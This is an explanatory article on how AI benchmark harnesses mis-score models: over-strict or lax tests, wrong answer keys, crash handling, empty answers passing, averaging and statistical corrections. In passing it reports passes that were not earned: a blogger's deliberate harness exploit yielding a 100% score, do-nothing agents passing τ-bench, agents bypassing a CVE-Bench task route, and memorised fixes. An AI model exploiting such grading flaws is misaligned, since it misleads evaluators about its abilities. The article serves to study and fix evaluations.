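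In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that enforced a particular implementation, 18.8% had tests that checked unrequested functions, and 5.1% had other problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. By July, it had audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrawn the recommendation.

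The two audits produced very different percentages, mainly because they selected tasks in different ways:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 by agents, 249 by engineers |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% and 87.1% |
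| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16.4% | 27.4% and 34.1% |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model found difficult, where faulty tests are most likely. For SWE-bench Verified as a whole, the audit establishes a minimum of 16.4%. The audit could find few, if any, tests that were too easy to pass, because o3 would usually have passed them and OpenAI left such tasks out of the review. The filter for SWE-Bench Pro covered both kinds of fault, but the engineers reviewed only the tasks it flagged, so their 34.1% excludes any faults it missed.

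Models can pass some broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best model passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If the agents were right about which tasks were broken, only 72.6% of the benchmark was sound, so that model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105 of 249. Some of these tasks probably had tests that checked too little. On others, the model may have guessed or memorized the missing details.

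Over-strict tests can favour a model that has memorised the original fix over one that writes an equally good fix of its own. The original fixes are public, and a model that saw one during training may reproduce the name or value the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django, the web framework involved, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

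### How much strict tests lower scores

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to measure how many tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that would reject a reasonable fix. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and a task was flagged if both models thought it had this problem. They flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. In one of these, a date-selection widget in Django crashed when given a very large year, month or day. The description asks only that it stop crashing, but the test requires it to return the exact text "0-0-0".

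The 30 leading submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. This gap could simply mean that the flagged tasks are harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the doubtful requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the new tests. With the looser tests, 61% passed.

Loosening any test will let more patches pass, so Aggarwal and Hu also loosened the tests for tasks that neither model had flagged. Of the patches that had failed those tests, 29% now passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The loosened tests had probably accepted some incomplete work, and the same may be true of the flagged tasks.

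If all the newly passing patches on flagged tasks were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points, and 28 of the 30 submissions would change rank, some by up to ten places. Aggarwal and Hu present these gains as an upper bound. The comparison with unflagged tasks suggests that the true gains are smaller but still large enough to matter when leading submissions are only a point or two apart.

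An October 2026 overhaul of SWE-Bench Pro shows what happens when someone adds the missing details. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. They sorted the tasks by the main defect in each:

| Defect | Tasks | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| The grading program or test environment is faulty | 247 | Lowers them |
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | 141 | Lowers them |
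| Tests check too little, or only incidental details | 34 | Raises them |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 22 | Raises them |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Lowers them |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

The total is 66% of the benchmark, about twice OpenAI's estimate, but it includes every task that needed its own edit. Many edits in the first row fixed problems that would have changed a result only occasionally. For instance, the old program often ran all of a project's tests when it needed only a few, which sometimes used up the computer's memory.

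In one task, agents had to list the applications on a Mac, using the folder's name for any application whose own name was unreadable. Agents therefore reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample", and every system Dan and colleagues had tried failed it. After they added a sentence to the instructions about removing the ".app" ending, all five systems they compared solved the task. They repaired the instructions of 27 tasks, 18 of which no system had solved before.

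Sixteen of the discarded tasks listed a whole file as required instead of only the relevant tests, so under all-or-nothing scoring, a failure anywhere in the file would fail a correct patch. If such a file contained 50 unrelated tests, and each failed by chance 0.5% of the time, a correct patch would fail on 22% of attempts.

Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%), and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those on the old version, because Dan and colleagues also removed 89 tasks and cut off the agents' internet access. But they make it unlikely that the leading models' remaining failures on the old version came mostly from a lack of programming skill.

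### Tests that check too little

Low-coverage tests raise scores by passing incomplete work. Dan and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to add a cache, which keeps recent data for reuse. The tests covered only what happened when something went wrong, so an agent could pass with a cache that never saved anything and always reported finding nothing.

The all-or-nothing rule requires a patch to pass every test, but it can't penalise failures that the tests don't cover. In an extreme case, TauBench counted empty responses as successes.

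Faults of this kind are harder to find than over-strict tests, because a developer has a reason to investigate when a good patch fails, but few people look closely at a pass. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Dan and colleagues put 34 tasks, or 4.7%, in the category closest to low coverage. The three figures come from different procedures, but the spread suggests that reviewers disagree about how much a test should cover.

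Tests that are too lenient may affect scores as much as tests that are too strict. Aggarwal and Hu cite an earlier project, SWE-ABS, that added tests to SWE-benchVerified. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. At that rate, a submission that had solved 375 of the 500 tasks would lose about 75, more than the 33 to 60 it might gain from looser tests. The new tests could be too strict, so it is unclear whether scores on SWE-bench Verified are too high or too low overall.

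Under all-or-nothing scoring, each added test may catch an incomplete patch, but it may also wrongly reject a complete one. If a suite grows from 10 tests to 50 and each test independently fails a complete patch 0.5% of the time, the share of complete patches rejected rises from 5% to 22%.

### Wrong answers in the key

Sometimes the comparison works but the stored answer is wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems written and checked by experts. A correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. Epoch AI reported in a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

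Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, after human review. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of problems:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The error rate was similar in both groups, at 43% and 38%. But Epoch AI removed 14% of the hardest problems and fewer than 2% of the others, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to repair.

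If every error had made the harness reject the right answer, someone who solved all 350 original problems would have scored 58%. The real maximum score was probably higher, since an error in a problem's wording doesn't always change its answer. A wrong key can also raise a score, because the harness gives the point to a model that makes the same mistake as the problem's author.

Scores from before and after the update therefore measure slightly different things. Removing 12 of the 350 problems has only a small effect by itself. A model that had solved 175 problems, none of them among those removed, would go from 50% to 51.8%. The 135 corrections could change scores far more. An evaluator can regrade saved answers if only the key changed, but has to run the model again on any question that changed.

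## Blank, failed and missing parts, and the averages taken over them

Some answers never reach the comparison with the answer key because the model returns nothing, the program running it crashes, time runs out, or a length limit cuts off the reply. The harness still has to score them, and a careless default can mark any of these failures as correct.

### Four ways to treat a crash

Suppose a model attempts 100 items. It gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and the other 20 crash.

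| Treatment of the 20 crashes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 60 / 80 | 75% |
| Retry each one once | 72 / 100 | 72% |
| Count them as right by mistake | 80 / 100 | 80% |

The third row assumes that the retries go like the first attempts, so 12 succeed, four give wrong answers, and four crash again and count as wrong. Each further round of retries brings the score closer to 75%. If all the items are alike, retrying until nothing crashes gives the same expected score as leaving out the items that crashed.

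Harnesses have different defaults. Harbor, which now runs Terminal-Bench, treats a missing result as 0 (Harbor, *Metrics*), which gives 60% here. Inspect normally stops the evaluation at the first error. If the evaluator sets it to continue, it doesn't score the failed items (UK AISI, *Handling Errors*), which gives 75%. Another setting grades whatever the agent had produced before it crashed and includes the result in the average.

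Readers can't interpret a success rate without knowing how it counts attempts that end without a score. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a study of safeguards for agents that use tools, states that it counts these attempts as failures, so every rate on its customer-service benchmark covers the same 278 tasks.

In the example, the model would have scored between 60% and 80% if nothing had crashed. Leaving the crashes out amounts to assuming that 15 of those 20 items would have been right, which is often too generous. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on memory and processing power. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of tasks crashed. Tripling the limits reduced this to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway.

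With no limits, crashes fell to 0.5% and the success rate was six percentage points higher than under the strictest limits. Almost four of those points came from the step between triple limits and none, although that step reduced crashes by only 1.6 points. The extra memory must therefore have helped the agent solve tasks it had previously failed without crashing. Evaluators who remove every limit to avoid crashes also make the test easier.

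### Whose failure it was

It would be unfair to mark a model wrong because the evaluator's server lost power, but some crashes result from the model's own choices. One Terminal-Bench task requires a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Anthropic found that some models began by installing several large software libraries and, under tight memory limits, ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory. Leaving these crashes out of the average would hide the difference between the two approaches.

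Timeouts are just as ambiguous. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, reports that moving an OpenAI model from one scaffold to another lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points, and that a larger budget for each task closed the gap. The model could solve those tasks but took too long with the second scaffold, which matters to someone with a deadline but isn't evidence that the model lacks the skill. On some tasks in GAIA2, another agent benchmark, the simulation never produced the events the task depended on. Terminal-Bench's *harbor index* reports that every attempt at these tasks timed out, whatever the agent did. Retries can't help here, and the only sensible remedy is to repair or remove the task.

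UK AISI's Inspect treats failures by the tested model differently from failures by the grading model. A blank reply, or one without the requested format, scores 0 and counts toward the average. If a language model used as the grader returns an unreadable verdict, Inspect leaves the item unscored. This division is sensible, but the unscored items may not be typical. For example, a grading model might fail more often on long or unusual answers, which some models write more often than others.

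Better resource limits can reduce the number of doubtful cases. Terminal-Bench 4.0 recalibrated the time, memory and processors allowed for each task, and the remaining errors are mostly refusals and replies that exceeded the length limit. Giving these a 0 is easier to defend because both come from the model.

Retries can also bias scores. UK AISI warns that if a bug in the agent affects only certain inputs, those inputs get extra attempts. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on every item, but on some items half of its failures are crashes. One retry after each crash raises its success rate on those items to 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.50, or 62.5%, so the bug raises the agent's overall score. UK AISI recommends checking whether retried items have significantly different results from the rest.

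Failed gradings can also go unreported when each item is run several times. If one run of an item is right and another is unscored, Inspect by default gives the item an average of 1.0 and lists no unscored items. An item with one right run and nine unscored ones would get the same score as an item with ten right runs. An evaluator has to look at the individual runs to find these cases.

### When only some parts are missing

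Suppose a question has ten parts, and the reply hits its length limit after answering seven, six of them correctly. If the harness counts the missing parts as wrong, proportional credit gives 0.60. If it divides by the number of parts answered, the score is 6/7, or 0.86. A harness that can't parse an unfinished reply would give 0.

Dividing the score by the number of parts answered rewards a model for skipping difficult parts. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that answers one part correctly and omits nine can get full credit. Even a blank answer can pass, because in many programming languages a check that every entry in a list is correct returns "true" for an empty list. A harness can avoid these errors by taking the number of parts from the answer key rather than from the model's answer.

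### Doing nothing and passing

*Improving a Coding Agent Harness*, by the security blogger joe-b-security, reports that a small nine-billion-parameter model scored 100% on ten Terminal-Bench tasks without solving any of them. The blogger had deliberately triggered a bug that made the old harness count an empty set of test results as a pass. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* says that the newer harness no longer uses the old program for reading test output. Each task now writes its own result, and an attempt with no result gets 0 by default.

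A default value caused a similar error in a harness for comparing agents on machine-learning research. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) describes a system in which two components, one written in Python and the other in Go, interpreted a value differently. A default setting in one hid the verdict the other had calculated, so the system recorded every script failure as a success. Neither the tests of individual functions nor the tests of the whole system caught the error, and the output looked normal. Gilda and Gilda found it only by examining the database in detail. In the example with 100 items, the same error would have produced a score of 80%.

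A harness can pass an empty response even when it works as designed. τ-bench tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. The harness counts such a task as a success if the database is unchanged at the end. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed about 35% of the airline tasks.

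A score on those tasks is therefore hard to interpret. A model that scores 60% and passes every impossible task has completed only 22 of every 62 tasks that required it to do something, or 35%.

Zhu and colleagues developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from problems like this and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. In seven, an agent could pass without having the ability the benchmark was meant to test, or fail despite having it. Seven had grading methods that didn't reliably show whether the agent had done the task, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. In WebArena, where agents operate websites, the right answer to some questions is "N/A", and the language model grading them accepted an empty reply.

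The problem persists in τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the official grading of 146 airline and banking tasks by running an agent that did nothing. The agent got full marks on 23 of them, all airline tasks. If the airline set has the same 50 tasks that *LEANGUARD* used, doing nothing would score 46% on it. In those 23 tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, and the harness doesn't require any particular information in the agent's messages. τ²-bench includes criteria for what the agent should say, which a language model could check, but they don't count towards the score on any task.

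A harness can pass the do-nothing test and still check too little. On another 33 tasks, the harness rejected the idle agent but accepted at least one run with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. It rejected only about half of such runs on those tasks.

### Averages over parts, items and categories

Once every part has a verdict, the harness has to average them. Suppose a model gets nine of ten parts right on one item and fails another item that has only one part. Its score is 9/11, or 82%, when averaged over all the parts, but (0.9 + 0) / 2, or 45%, when averaged over the two items.

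The average over parts gives the ten-part item ten times as much influence. This makes sense if each part is a separate piece of work of about the same size, but the number of parts often depends on how the author happened to divide the answer. If the author had divided the second answer into five parts and the model had got them all wrong, the average over parts would have fallen to 9/15, or 60%, while the average over items would still be 45%.

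The same question arises with repeated runs. According to Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, Inspect averages the runs of each item first and then averages the items. The number of runs per task varies a lot on the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. A reanalysis posted on LessWrong, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, therefore gives every task the same weight, so a task run 50 times doesn't count ten times as much as one run five times.

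Many benchmarks also group their items into categories. Gilda and Gilda cite a classifier of toxic comments that had an F1 score of 88.76% when every decision counted equally and 67.98% when every category counted equally. The second score is lower because the classifier did worse on the less common categories.

They also rescored HELM Lite, a Stanford leaderboard with 54 models and ten sets of tests. When they ranked each model by its lowest score instead of its mean, none of the original top five stayed in the top five, and one model moved 21 places. But the lowest score was often on a translation test, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation. Even a good translation can score well below 1, so ranking by the minimum may mostly have ranked the models on translation. Taking a minimum makes sense only when the scores are on comparable scales.

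### Weighted levels in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 combines several of these choices in one score. The benchmark consists of games without instructions, each with several levels, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model completes it in *a*, the level score is

min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>)

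A model that takes 20 actions against a baseline of 10 earns 0.25, and one that takes 100 earns 0.01. An unfinished level earns 0. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number because later levels are harder.

In a game with five levels, the weights add to 15, so a model that finishes only the first four can earn at most 10/15, or 66.7%. An unweighted average would allow 80%. A second limit keeps the maximum at 66.7% even if the model beats the baseline on all four levels. Without it, four scores of 1.15 would give 76.7%.

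The total is a plain average over games, so a game with six levels counts as much as one with ten. The last level makes up 29% (6/21) of the score for a six-level game and 18% (10/55) for a ten-level one.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists two changes to this system on 14 April 2026. The baseline for each level changed from the second-best human result to the median, and the cap on a level score rose from 1.0 to 1.15. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the old baseline, however well someone played afterwards. Under the old cap, a player who was far better than the baseline on every level but one finished below 100%.

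Either change can make a large difference to one player's score. If the second-best person took 10 actions on a level and the median person took 15, a model that takes 15 scores 0.44 against the second-best person and 1 against the median. Suppose a player easily beats the baseline on four levels of a five-level game but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on level 3. The game score is (12 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 85%, with the old cap and (12 × 1.15 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 97%, with the new one.

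Overall, however, ARC Prize found that scores rose by only about half a percentage point for both humans and models. One reason may be that the median covers only the people who completed the level. When their number is even, ARC Prize takes the slower of the two middle results. If only two or three people finished, the median is still the second-best result, so the baseline doesn't change. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished the last level, which has the largest weight.

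ARC Prize leaves people who fail a level out of that level's human baseline, but gives a model that fails it a 0. In one public game, two of the 12 players finished, so the baseline for the last level is based on two unusually successful players.

The cap now determines most of the score for the strongest models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 98.6% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. In the second setup it took fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Taking half as many actions as the baseline would give a level score of 4, but the cap reduces this to 1.15. The game score also can't exceed 100%, so a model that needed even fewer actions would gain almost nothing.

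### How much evidence the parts provide

The 400 parts in a benchmark of 100 four-part items are seldom independent pieces of evidence. The parts of an item may depend on the same passage, diagram or calculation, so a model that misunderstands it is likely to get several parts wrong.

Suppose a model gets 80% of the parts right. If the parts were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

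or 2 percentage points. Now suppose that the verdicts on any two parts of the same item have a correlation of 0.5. When the model gets one part wrong, the chance that it also gets another part of that item wrong is then 60%, instead of 20%.

Let *v* be the variance of one verdict, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and ρ the correlation. The number of right parts in an item with *k* parts has variance

*kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)ρ*v* = *kv*(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

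The first term is the variance that independent parts would have, and the second is the variance added when parts tend to be right or wrong together. With four parts and a correlation of 0.5, the total variance is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times the first term, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2.5, from 2.0 to 3.2 points.

| Correlation within items | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent parts |
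|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 points | 400 |
| 0.25 | 2.6 points | 229 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 points | 160 |
| 1 | 4.0 points | 100 |

An evaluator who ignored the correlation would report a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 84%, when it should be about 74% to 86%.

Crashes alone can create this correlation. Suppose 5% of the items crash and lose all four parts, and the model's errors on the other items are independent. If the overall part accuracy is still 80%, the correlation is 0.21 and the standard error is almost 2.6 points.

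Evaluators can avoid the mistake without estimating the correlation. If every item has the same number of parts, they can calculate a score for each item, take the standard deviation of those scores and divide it by the square root of the number of items. If the number of parts or runs differs between items, they can repeatedly draw random samples of whole items and measure how much the result varies. The Terminal-Bench reanalysis used this second method, with tasks as the items, and found that the top two agents were statistically tied.

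The same arithmetic is useful for deciding how to enlarge a benchmark. With a correlation of 0.5, going from four parts per item to eight would reduce the standard error only from 3.2 to 3.0 points. Adding 100 four-part items instead would require the same number of new parts and reduce the standard error to 2.2 points.

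## How grading errors are found and corrected

The builder of a harness can test it by giving it answers whose correct score is known. These tests are quick and don't require running a model, but they miss some kinds of error, which turn up only when someone compares the harness with another grader or reads the answers.

### Tests with known scores

The first test is to submit the answer key itself, which must score 1 on every item. For agent benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver that carries out the reference solution. If the key fails, the parser may be unable to read the stored answer, or the task may no longer work. If it passes, the harness may still reject other correct ways of writing the answer. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, used a harness that accepted the reference solutions to all 421 of its Python problems, but 257 of the prompts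 left out the function name that the tests call, so a correct program that used a different name failed. After Fetanat added the names and collected new answers from the same model, the share of those problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 12% to 79%.

The second test is to submit blank, constant and random answers, which should score at the guessing floor. On 100 questions with four true/false statements each, coin flips should earn about 50% under proportional credit, so a result outside 45% to 55% would be suspicious. A blank answer should usually score 0, unless the rules give credit for leaving out wrong options.

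This check is stronger when the wrong answers look plausible. *AfterVibe* (2026) took 72 coding tasks whose correct code passed the tests, then ran the same tests on other code. Code from before the requested change passed 58% of the time, and code for a different task 51% of the time. Many of the tests were older than the change and checked little more than whether the program could be built. Zhu and colleagues also found that on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that rewarded doing nothing, an agent could pass another 2% of the airline tasks by printing the entire database, because the harness only searched the reply for the right text.

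Next, the builder can reorder the parts of an answer whose order doesn't matter and check that the score stays the same. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, calls this kind of check a metamorphic relation. The tester compares two related runs without needing to know the right result for either, so any saved model answer will work, including a partly correct one.

The fourth test is to correct one wrong part of an answer and check that the score does not fall. Suppose the key is 1200, 45 and 7, and a model writes "900, 45, 7", which has two of the three parts right. Correcting the first number to "1,200" should raise the score to 1, but a harness that splits at commas now finds four numbers, compares the first three by position and gives 0. Under all-or-nothing scoring both answers get 0, so the builder should also check the verdict on each part. If a Connections answer has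 two words in each other's groups, the tester has to move both back, because replacing only one would make the answer repeat a word.

These four tests find different faults:

| Fault in the harness | Submit the key | Submit blank or wrong answers | Reorder parts | Correct one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't read a matrix in the key | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Marks everything right | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
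| Compares unordered parts by position | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Splits "1,200" in two, though the key has 1200 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Has a wrong number in the key | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A builder can also test a harness's checks by putting faults into the harness on purpose. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) tested eight checks on 21 faulty versions of a grader in three settings. The checks found 54 of the 57 cases in which the fault changed the grader's behaviour in a detectable way. All three misses involved a grader that hid its own errors. The check meant to examine what happened after an error detected no error and recorded "not applicable". Chen wrote all the faults, so the detection rate may not hold for faults nobody has thought of.

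Chen's own earlier results contained a grading error. τ-bench's scoring function determines the correct final state of a task by resetting the database and running the reference solution, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. Chen's harness then scored each attempt a second time, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check. τ-bench's own program wasn't affected because it uses the first result and doesn't check the database again.

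### A second scorer and a random sample

Once models have produced real answers, the benchmark's builder can grade the saved copies with a second scorer and examine every disagreement. This can reveal correct answers in forms that nobody thought to test. But two scorers that use the same wrong answer key will agree on the wrong verdict, and the second scorer can have its own faults. For example, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* regraded old telecom results from τ²-bench with newer code, which rebuilt the simulation without the user's tools. The code printed a warning for each missing tool but still produced a normal-looking score.

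Rescoring also can't show what a model would have done with better instructions. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which describes corrections to a benchmark of office tasks, therefore reran GPT-4 on both versions instead of only rescoring its old answers. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) separates the two effects for a benchmark of scientific programming, in which each main problem consists of several subproblems:

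| GPT-5.5 | Subproblems solved | Main problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers, original tests | 160 | 13 |
| Original answers, corrected tests | 200 | 25 |
| New answers, corrected tests and instructions | 273 | 58 |

Correcting the tests raised the number of solved subproblems by a quarter but almost doubled the number of solved main problems, because one wrongly failed subproblem was enough to fail a main problem.

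The last check is to read a random sample of answers, including some that passed. A reader can find a wrong answer key or an overly strict test that every automatic check missed. Small samples can miss rare errors, though. If 1% of passes are wrong, a random sample of 100 passes has a 37% chance of containing none of the wrong ones.

### Correcting a score from the sample

A hand-checked sample can also be used to correct the overall score. Let *θ* be the true share of right answers, *f* the share of right answers that the harness fails, and *g* the share of wrong answers that it passes. The observed pass rate *p* is then

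*p* = *θ*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *θ*)*g*

and solving for the true rate gives

*θ* = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *f* − *g*)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace this correction to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. With an observed rate of 70%, 2% false passes and 10% false fails, the true rate is 0.68 / 0.88, or 77%. The numbers work out exactly for 2,200 answers:

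| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,530 | 170 | 1,700 |
| Wrong | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| Total | 1,540 | 660 | 2,200 |

The false-fail rate is 170 out of 1,700 right answers, or 10%. Someone who reads only failed answers will find that 170 out of 660, or 26%, were right. These percentages are easy to confuse. Using the shares of wrong verdicts among fails and among passes in the formula would give a "corrected" score of 94%. A reviewer who samples passes and fails separately should use a different formula:

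true rate = *p* × (share of passes that are right) + (1 − *p*) × (share of fails that are right)

This also gives 77% here.

With these error rates, the harness overstates the score of any model whose true rate is below *g* / (*f* + *g*), or 17%, and understates the score of any model above that. The measured gap between two models is also 12% smaller than the true gap.

The correction adds uncertainty because the grader's error rates are estimated from a sample. Suppose reviewers check 200 randomly chosen answers and find that about 155 are right and 45 are wrong. The variance formula from Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 82% for the true rate, compared with about 75% to 79% if the error rates were known exactly. Most of the additional uncertainty comes from the false-fail rate, so checking more right answers helps most for a model this strong, while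 the false-pass rate matters more for a weak model.

Very small samples can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that decided whether recommended products were in a catalogue. For one dataset, the hand-checked sample contained only three products that were not in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The formula also becomes unstable when *f* + *g* is close to 1, because the harness is then hardly better than chance.

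The correction assumes that the human labels are right and that the error rates in the sample apply to all the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing the rates for another model also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate on both models. That assumption is often false, because models format their answers differently. If a second model also had an observed score of 70% but a false-fail rate of 20%, its true score would be 87%.

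The assumption is especially doubtful under all-or-nothing scoring, where a wrong answer passes only if the harness misses every mistake in it. A model that usually makes one mistake therefore has a much higher false-pass rate per item than one that makes several. To correct an all-correct rate, evaluators should check whole items separately for each model.

### Language models as checkers

Hand-checking is slow, so evaluators often have a language model read the answers. Fetanat's November 2026 study shows that this can go badly wrong. Fetanat repeated an earlier evaluation of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two versions of it further trained to write code. In the first run, fewer than 1% of each model's answers were invalid Python. In the second, the original model was as reliable as before, but 63% and 67% of the trained versions' answers were invalid, mostly because of an extra closing bracket.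 Fetanat could not determine why, because the records of the first run were incomplete.

The judge, a larger Qwen model, received each problem, a reference solution and the answer, but didn't run the code. It approved about 60% of the invalid answers. For the version with more invalid answers, the share of problems with at least one approved answer in 32 attempts fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%.

Counting a problem as solved after one approval makes false passes far more damaging. Even a judge that wrongly approved only 2% of bad answers would approve at least one of 128 independent bad answers 92% of the time. With 128 attempts per problem, the same trained version scored as follows:

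| Check on the same answers | Problems with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Judge approves | 96.4% |
| Judge approves and the code is valid Python | 66.5% |
| Code passes the tests | 28.3% |

The last figure is probably too low because of the missing function names. But code that Python can't parse will certainly fail, so the first figure is much too high. Fetanat recommends reporting the share of valid answers next to any judge's score, since a syntax check takes little compute and doesn't require running the code.

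Fetanat also added one extra bracket to answers from the original model, and the judge's approval rate fell only from 84% to 60%. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) tested model graders similarly, by putting seven different errors into copies of one project. The unchanged copy averaged 95%. The only error that lowered the mark substantially was a script that made up random data and attributed it to the US Geological Survey. The other errors included a wrong headline finding and a test script that didn't test anything.

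A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. In *RubricCraft* (2026), a judge graded the same 242 spreadsheets three times. When the files contained formulas without their calculated values, its pass-or-fail verdict changed on about 15% of the spreadsheets, and it passed between 43% and 62% of the wrong ones. Calculating the values first made its verdicts more consistent, but under one of the better rubrics it still passed about 41% of the wrong spreadsheets. A judge may therefore be more useful for choosing which answers a person should review than for replacing that person, who should also check some of the answers the judge passed.

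### Where people look for errors

People are more likely to look for grading errors when a strong model fails than when it passes. Reviewing only the fails can never lower a score. In the example with 2,200 answers, this review would change the 170 false fails to passes and leave the ten false passes, for a score of 77.7%, slightly above the true 77.3%. If the false-pass rate were 20% instead of 2%, the reviewed score would be 81.8%.

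The distortion is larger in comparisons between models. If two models have the same true rate of 77.3% and someone reviews only one model's failed answers, that model will appear to lead by 77.7% to 70%. The CORE-Bench correction had this problem because the team checked Opus 4.5's answers from only one scaffold.

Some scores rise after grading corrections even when passes and failures are checked equally. *SciCode-Verified* applied the same corrected tests to every saved answer. Each model had at most six subproblems change from pass to fail, while GPT-5.5 had a net gain of 40, so the original tests had wrongly failed far more answers than they had wrongly passed.

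Auditors who start from suspicious successes tend to find passes that were not earned. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently succeeded at one type of attack in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The task required agents to make the website contact the target server, but they could reach the server directly. Closing this route lowered success rates by 10%. Zhu and colleagues recommend investigating surprising results, such as agents that fail easy tasks or succeed only on hard ones.

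### Low baselines in reinforcement learning

Grading errors that lower a model's starting score can make a later improvement look larger. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers that reported gains in reasoning from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good answers. In most of them, the model's score before this training was well below the score reported by its developers or independent evaluators. In several, the trained model did worse than the original did when properly evaluated. Chandak and colleagues suggest that better parsing, correct formats and recommended settings might have produced much of the improvement without any training.

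One of the seven papers reported that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points. The paper's starting score for the model was about 49%, but an independent evaluation had found 64.3%. Measured from 64.3%, the gain would be only about six points.

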